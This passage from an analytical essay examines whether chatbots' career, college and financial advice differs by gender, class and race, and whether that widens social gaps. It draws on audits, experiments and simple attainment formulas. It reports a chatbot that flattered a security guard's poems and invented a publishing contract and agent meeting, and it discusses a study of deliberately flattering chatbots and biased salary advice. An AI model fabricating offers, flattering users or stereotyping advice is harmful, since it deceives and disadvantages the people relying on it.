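Born and colleagues accept that the models may reflect real averages, since women may on the whole care more about flexibility. But they object that an average is a poor basis for advising someone who has not said what she wants. They also cite research by Amen Jalal in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike once people saw how much pay those terms would cost them over the long run. A chatbot could give every candidate that information and then ask about their priorities.

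The requests that included names used only names typical of white Americans. The result may not apply to Black, Hispanic or Asian women, because their names could lead a model to make different assumptions about their pay or family lives. Names can also suggest social class. Using several names for each gender reduced this problem but could not remove it.

In the older audit, by Geiger and colleagues in 2024, ChatGPT's salary advice varied less with the candidate's gender than with their university or degree subject, and it varied most with the version of ChatGPT. At the time, free users could send GPT-4o about ten messages in three hours before ChatGPT switched them to the older GPT-3.5, while subscribers paying $20 a month could send about 80. Two graduates with identical qualifications could therefore get different salary advice because only one could afford the subscription, even if neither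 had mentioned money.

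## Whether differing advice reinforces social stratification

The claim that chatbots reinforce social stratification through their advice depends on five others:

1. The advice differs between people who are alike except for their income, gender or race.
2. Nothing in their circumstances justifies the difference.
3. People act on the advice.
4. The advice is worse for equality than what they would otherwise hear.
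5. The effects add up over a lifetime or across a population.

Audits support the first of these, but unevenly. Models repeatedly suggested lower salaries to women than to men, and several set lower expectations for low-income students when the prompt contained little else about them. The direction of racial differences varied with the cue, the task and the model. Fewer studies address the rest of the argument, and some of the best ones are about human advisers.

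### Advice that fits the advisee's means

A good adviser would tell a student whose parents have no money that borrowing for college is riskier for her than for a richer student, because she would have to repay the loan alone if she dropped out. An adviser who kept quiet because they thought more poor students should go to college would be using her to pursue a social goal against her own interests. As with starting a business, honest advice about the risk can still help maintain the divide between rich and poor, but the main problem in that case is the price of college.

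A tight budget is a good reason to explain what an expensive university's grants would cover, but it doesn't justify leaving the university out.

Gender is usually a proxy for something the advisee can state directly, such as plans to have children or an attitude to risk. Where gender itself matters, it may not support the usual advice. For example, women's retirement savings have to last longer because women live longer than men on average, which is a reason to save more but hardly a reason to hold fewer stocks.

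A person's race doesn't show what they want or can afford, but it can affect how other people treat them. Some chatbots recommended larger emergency funds to Black workers, which may be sensible if discrimination makes it harder for them to find a new job. But by saving more, they also bear a cost of that discrimination.

### Averages in place of facts

If a model's only information about someone is their group, using the group's average can reduce its mistakes, but it can also turn a modest difference between groups into a much larger difference in advice. Suppose that 60 of every 100 richer students and 40 of every 100 poorer students would finish a four-year degree. If the model recommends college whenever a student is more likely than not to finish, it will recommend it to every richer student and no poorer ones, so a 20-point gap in completion rates becomes a 100-point gap in recommendations.

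The model is wrong about 40 students in each group. It discourages 40 poorer students who would have graduated and encourages 40 richer students who will drop out. Asking about grades would help it distinguish between students within each group.

Assumptions about what a group wants on average can also be wrong. *Informed Choices* (Gallen and Wasserman, 2026) found that working professionals brought up work/life balance more often when a female student asked them about careers. But in the paper's survey of students at the same university, women wanted significantly less information about work/life balance than men did.

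Advisers don't always drop the assumption when they learn facts about the individual, either. Gallen and Wasserman also asked 2,500 professionals how they would divide their time in a conversation with an invented graduate. When the graduate was a woman, hints about how much she cared about work/life balance changed what the professionals thought she wanted to discuss, but not how long they would spend discussing the job's hours.

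### When different treatment is fair

Some researchers think that the field has been too quick to equate fairness with identical treatment. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) attributes this partly to how easy it is to change the group in a prompt and check whether the answer changes. Advice audits use the same test, so a gap in advice between groups does not by itself prove unfairness. The paper also warns that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination and makes the differences between them look fixed and legitimate.

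A later paper, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), illustrates the distinction with two questions. The first is whether there should be efforts to increase the number of Black or white Americans working as sewing machine operators, and the second is the same question about college teachers. A model should favour neither group as machine operators without evidence that one is under-represented, but a history of under-representation among college teachers can justify a special effort.

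Both questions are about policy, and their answers don't fully apply to individual advice. A Black student who asks whether to become a professor is asking about his own career, not how many Black professors there should be. Under-representation is a good reason to make sure he hears about the career, particularly if he knows nobody in it, but a weak reason to recommend it if he would rather be a nurse.

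### Choices with no correct answer

A sceptic could reply that advice cannot wrong anyone when the choice has no correct answer. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* gives this objection some support. Besides transformative choices, it describes hard choices, in which the best options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. AI can help someone commit to one of these options, but it cannot discover that the option was the rational one all along. If marrying and staying single are on a par, a model that recommends marriage to one person and not to another has given neither a wrong answer.

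Unequal encouragement can be unfair even when nobody can know which choice is right. A lottery has no correct winner, but giving one group fewer tickets would be unfair. If nothing about the choice favours college for a surgeon's son over a welder's daughter, the model has no reason to encourage him more. The uncertainty also concerns only part of the decision. Nobody can tell the daughter what being a student will mean to her, but a model can reasonably estimate tuition, debt and later pay, which matter a great deal for stratification.

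Even if she later said she was happy with her choice, that would not show that the advice was fair. The same philosophy paper describes how systems that predict what people like can become more accurate by changing people's tastes. Someone who keeps watching the films Netflix recommends may come to like that kind of film. Similarly, a student whom a chatbot steers into a trade may grow to love it, and the advice will then look right even if it was unfair.

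Ji draws on the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai's idea of a "capacity to aspire", the ability to imagine a future and work towards it. People develop it through role models, stories, institutions and chances to experiment, so some people have more of it than others. A model's ranking can hide some paths, and people who have never met anyone who took a path are the least likely to notice that it is missing.

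More encouragement is not always the remedy. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, offered him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent. The chatbot had invented both the contract and the meeting. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. Encouragement would have helped him only if it had reflected his real chances.

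### Whether people follow the advice

People say they follow a lot of AI advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 British adults. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

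Giving the model personal details about participants, including demographics, raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers suggest that the advice fitted people's situations better. If so, the information that lets a model stereotype someone may also make its advice more persuasive. Younger people were more likely to follow the advice, but the researchers found no clear difference by gender or education.

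These figures are weaker evidence about major decisions than they seem. People reported their own behaviour, and some would have done the same thing without the advice. Participants reported following career advice less often than health advice (65% against 73%), and the career figure counts both updating a CV and leaving a profession as following advice. The rate of following advice stayed above 60% even when another model rated the advice as high-stakes, but most participants brought fairly minor problems.

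Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured choices directly. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, or deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and were then randomly assigned to decide alone or after talking to a chatbot. For some conversations, the researchers had told the chatbot to be more flattering than usual.

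For each task, the researchers calculated

D = average choice of people leaning one way − average choice of people leaning the other way

D was smaller after a conversation, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, even though 62% of the points the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. It should have been larger if chatbots push people further in the direction they already favour. The chatbot told to flatter users brought people together less, but did not drive them apart compared with no conversation. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected chatbots to increase the distance.

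This is good evidence that a flattering chatbot need not confirm what people already intend to do. If poorer students lean away from college and richer ones towards it, a similar effect would narrow the gap between them. But the experiment involved small sums and conversations of about three minutes, and a leaning someone formed a minute ago is probably easier to change than one a family has encouraged for eighteen years.

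The opening message also told the chatbot which way the user was leaning, but not the user's class or race. Conlon and Schwardmann think they got their result because users expect some flattery, discount it, and keep the useful information. But a student can't discount a slant that depends on her parents' income in this way, because she never sees what the chatbot told her richer classmate.

### What human advisers do

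Without a chatbot, people would often ask a friend or relative, and the homophily that concerns Ngangoue and colleagues may also make such advice more persuasive. *Information Resonance* (Malmendier, Oprea and Veldkamp, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between options such as charities and small investments after hearing a stranger's recommendation and one fact about the stranger. They were 1.83 times as likely to follow the recommendation if the fact was also true of them. A shared love of dogs had more influence than a shared race or gender. A chatbot has no hometown or childhood to share, so it may be less persuasive than a neighbour even when its advice is broader.

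School counsellors have shown a class preference similar to that of language models. In 2005, *Class, Race Factor into Counselor's College Recommendations*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, reported a study based on 1,700 replies to a survey of 20,000 counsellors. The counsellors were more likely to recommend four-year colleges to students from richer families, whatever the students' grades, gender or race. Class mattered more than race, and the racial difference for four-year colleges favoured Black students. When Adamczyk and colleagues had models play a counsellor two decades later, class again produced the clearest gaps, and some Black students scored above the control.

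Other tests of counsellors have found a bias against Black girls. In one, described in Harvard Kennedy School's *Do School Counselors Exhibit Bias in Recommending Students for Advanced Coursework?*, 152 people with counselling experience rated student profiles for Advanced Placement Calculus, a college-level course taught in high school. They were 20 percentage points less likely to recommend a strong student with a Black girl's name than the same student with no name.

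*What's in a Name?* (Francis, de Oliveira and Dimmitt, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that white boys were more likely to get a recommendation even after allowing for how well prepared they seemed. Contrary to what the earlier result suggests, hiding names didn't improve any group's chances and could harm them. So it is far from certain that a chatbot that ignored names would give anyone better advice than a counsellor who saw them.

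Good counsellors do more than give advice. They can get exam fees waived, write references and sit with a student while she fills in a form. In *Better School Counselors, Better Outcomes* (Education Next, 2020), Christine Mulhern compared students at the many Massachusetts schools that assign counsellors by surname, which is close to random. Students whose counsellor was one standard deviation better than average were 1.7 percentage points more likely to attend a four-year college, and the benefits were generally larger for low-income students. A school that replaced its counsellors with a chatbot could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor even if the chatbot treated everyone alike.

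The best evidence on career mentors comes from Gallen and Wasserman's main experiment. Real students sent messages to about 10,000 people who worked in finance, law, consulting or data science. The researchers randomly chose whether each professional heard from a man or a woman. When students asked about a career's advantages and drawbacks, men and women were equally likely to get a reply, but replies to women were twice as likely to mention work/life balance. Only about 40 of these roughly 350 replies mentioned it, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

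Accurate information about work/life balance can discourage people from a career. The researchers showed over 400 students a message about a career, either with or without a passage on work/life balance. Those who read the passage expected longer hours and were less willing to attend a workshop on entering the field. By a rough calculation, informal conversations make the average female student view a job as if it paid 13.1% less, and the average male student as if it paid 3.4% less. Born and colleagues found a similar emphasis in language models, which ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women than for men.

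Many financial advisers earn commission, which gives them a further reason to treat clients differently. Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, sent trained men and women posing as clients with retirement savings to invest to all 65 local advisory firms in Hong Kong. In 38% of the visits, advisers recommended only individual risky securities, which expose a client to risk that a diversified fund would avoid. Firms that earned most of their money from trading gave this poor advice to men and women alike. Financial planning firms gave better advice overall, but worse advice to women than to men.

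Bhattacharya and colleagues think the planners expected women to know less about finance, and so to be less likely to notice bad advice and leave. *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from 27,000 meetings at a German bank. The bank's advisers were more likely to recommend expensive in-house funds to women and to give men a discount on fees.

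A chatbot that earns no commission lacks the incentive that commissions give financial planners. In *AI Financial Advice*, GPT-5.2 steered both men and women towards diversified funds, so a woman in Hong Kong might have done better with its slightly cautious advice than with a planner's. A company that sold places in its chatbot's recommendations would reintroduce the incentive.

The studies of people and of models measure different things, so they can't show whether people or models are more biased. But they make it hard to argue that unequal advice began with chatbots, or that someone who stopped using one would necessarily get fairer advice.

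### When the gap narrows and when it widens

A simple formula shows how different advice could change the gap between two groups. Let p be the share of a group that currently chooses an option, u the share of its members who follow the chatbot's advice, and a the rate at which the chatbot recommends the option to them. The share that chooses it afterwards is

p′ = (1 − u)p + ua

In an invented country, 85% of richer students and 50% of poorer ones go to college. A chatbot recommends college to 60% of the richer students and 50% of the poorer ones, and 20% of each group follow its advice. The new rates are

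richer: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.80

poorer: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.50

The gap in college attendance falls from 35 points to 30, although the chatbot favoured the richer students. It narrows only because fewer richer students go to college, not because more poor students do. If college would have been good for the richer students who stay away, the country has become more equal only by making some people worse off.

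Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives the new gap, G′, in terms of the old one, G:

G′ = (1 − u)G + u(a_richer − a_poorer)

If richer and poorer students follow a chatbot's advice equally often, the advice widens the gap in college attendance only if the gap in its recommendations is larger than the existing one. A chatbot can therefore recommend college more often to richer students and still reduce inequality, as long as its recommendations differ less than current attendance does. If it recommends college to each group at the rate that group already attends, the gap does not change.

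The table applies the formula to other invented cases. Uptake is 20% except in the fourth row.

| Advice | College recommended to richer / poorer | Attendance, richer / poorer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly favours richer students | 60% / 50% | 80% / 50% | 30 |
| Matches each group's current rate | 85% / 50% | 85% / 50% | 35 |
| Comes from a counsellor who strongly favours richer students | 80% / 40% | 84% / 48% | 36 |
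| Equally cautious with both, but 10% of richer and 40% of poorer students follow it | 30% / 30% | 79.5% / 42% | 37.5 |
| Recommends college to all richer students and no poorer ones | 100% / 0% | 88% / 40% | 48 |

The third row is the relevant comparison for a student who would otherwise have asked that counsellor. The chatbot in the first row also gives unequal advice, but the gap it leaves is six points smaller. The last row shows the result when a model turns averages into a yes or a no, as in the example of the students who would finish a degree.

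In the fourth case, the chatbot treats everyone the same, so an audit would find no bias. The gap still widens because poorer students rely on the chatbot more, perhaps because they have nobody else to ask. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear difference in uptake by education, which is mild evidence against this greater reliance, but they studied adults and mostly smaller problems.

The formula assumes that the people who follow the advice are typical of their group, and that the recommendation is unrelated to what they already planned. A chatbot that recommended college only to students who were going anyway would not affect attendance. An uptake of 20% may also be too high for a decision that depends heavily on grades and money. At that rate, attendance among the richer students falls by five points in the first case, about three times the change that Mulhern found for a much better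 counsellor.

### How small effects add up

Advice to one generation can affect the next if younger people copy older ones. Suppose each year's school-leavers start from the rates of the year before, and the chatbot's recommendations never change. After t years the gap is

G_t = A + (1 − u)^t × (G − A), where A = a_richer − a_poorer

With recommendation rates of 60% and 50%, the gap in behaviour falls from 35 points to about 18 after five years and gradually approaches 10. With rates of 100% and 0%, it grows to about 79 after five years. In the long run, the gap in behaviour approaches the gap in advice. But developers keep training new models on new text, and a model that learned each group's latest habits and recommended them would hold the gap in behaviour steady.

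Some evidence suggests that people copy older members of their own group. Malmendier and colleagues used US census data from 2005 to 2020 and found that young workers were more likely to choose an occupation as their first if older people of their ethnicity were over-represented in it locally, but only if those older people were also of their gender. They were less likely to choose it after those older people were laid off. Similar skills or barriers within a group could also explain these patterns.

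Copying can also affect the jobs themselves. Gallen and Wasserman point out that if talk of long hours keeps women out of a profession, the profession may be slower to change its hours, and the next woman who asks about it will also hear about long hours.

Small effects can accumulate over a person's life because major decisions build on one another. If getting ahead takes four steps, such as finishing college and buying a home, and a person has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If slightly discouraging advice lowers each chance to 48%, the chance of completing all four falls to 0.48⁴, or 5.3%, so about 15% fewer people succeed. A gap of two percentage points at any single step would be hard to detect in an audit.

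This calculation assumes that the advice always leans the same way, which is more likely if a person asks one chatbot about everything than if she asks four different people. But a model's leanings can change with its role, as Mistral 7B's did between advising students and judging applications. A poorer student could be harmed by a model's advice but helped by its judgment of her application, if she still applied.
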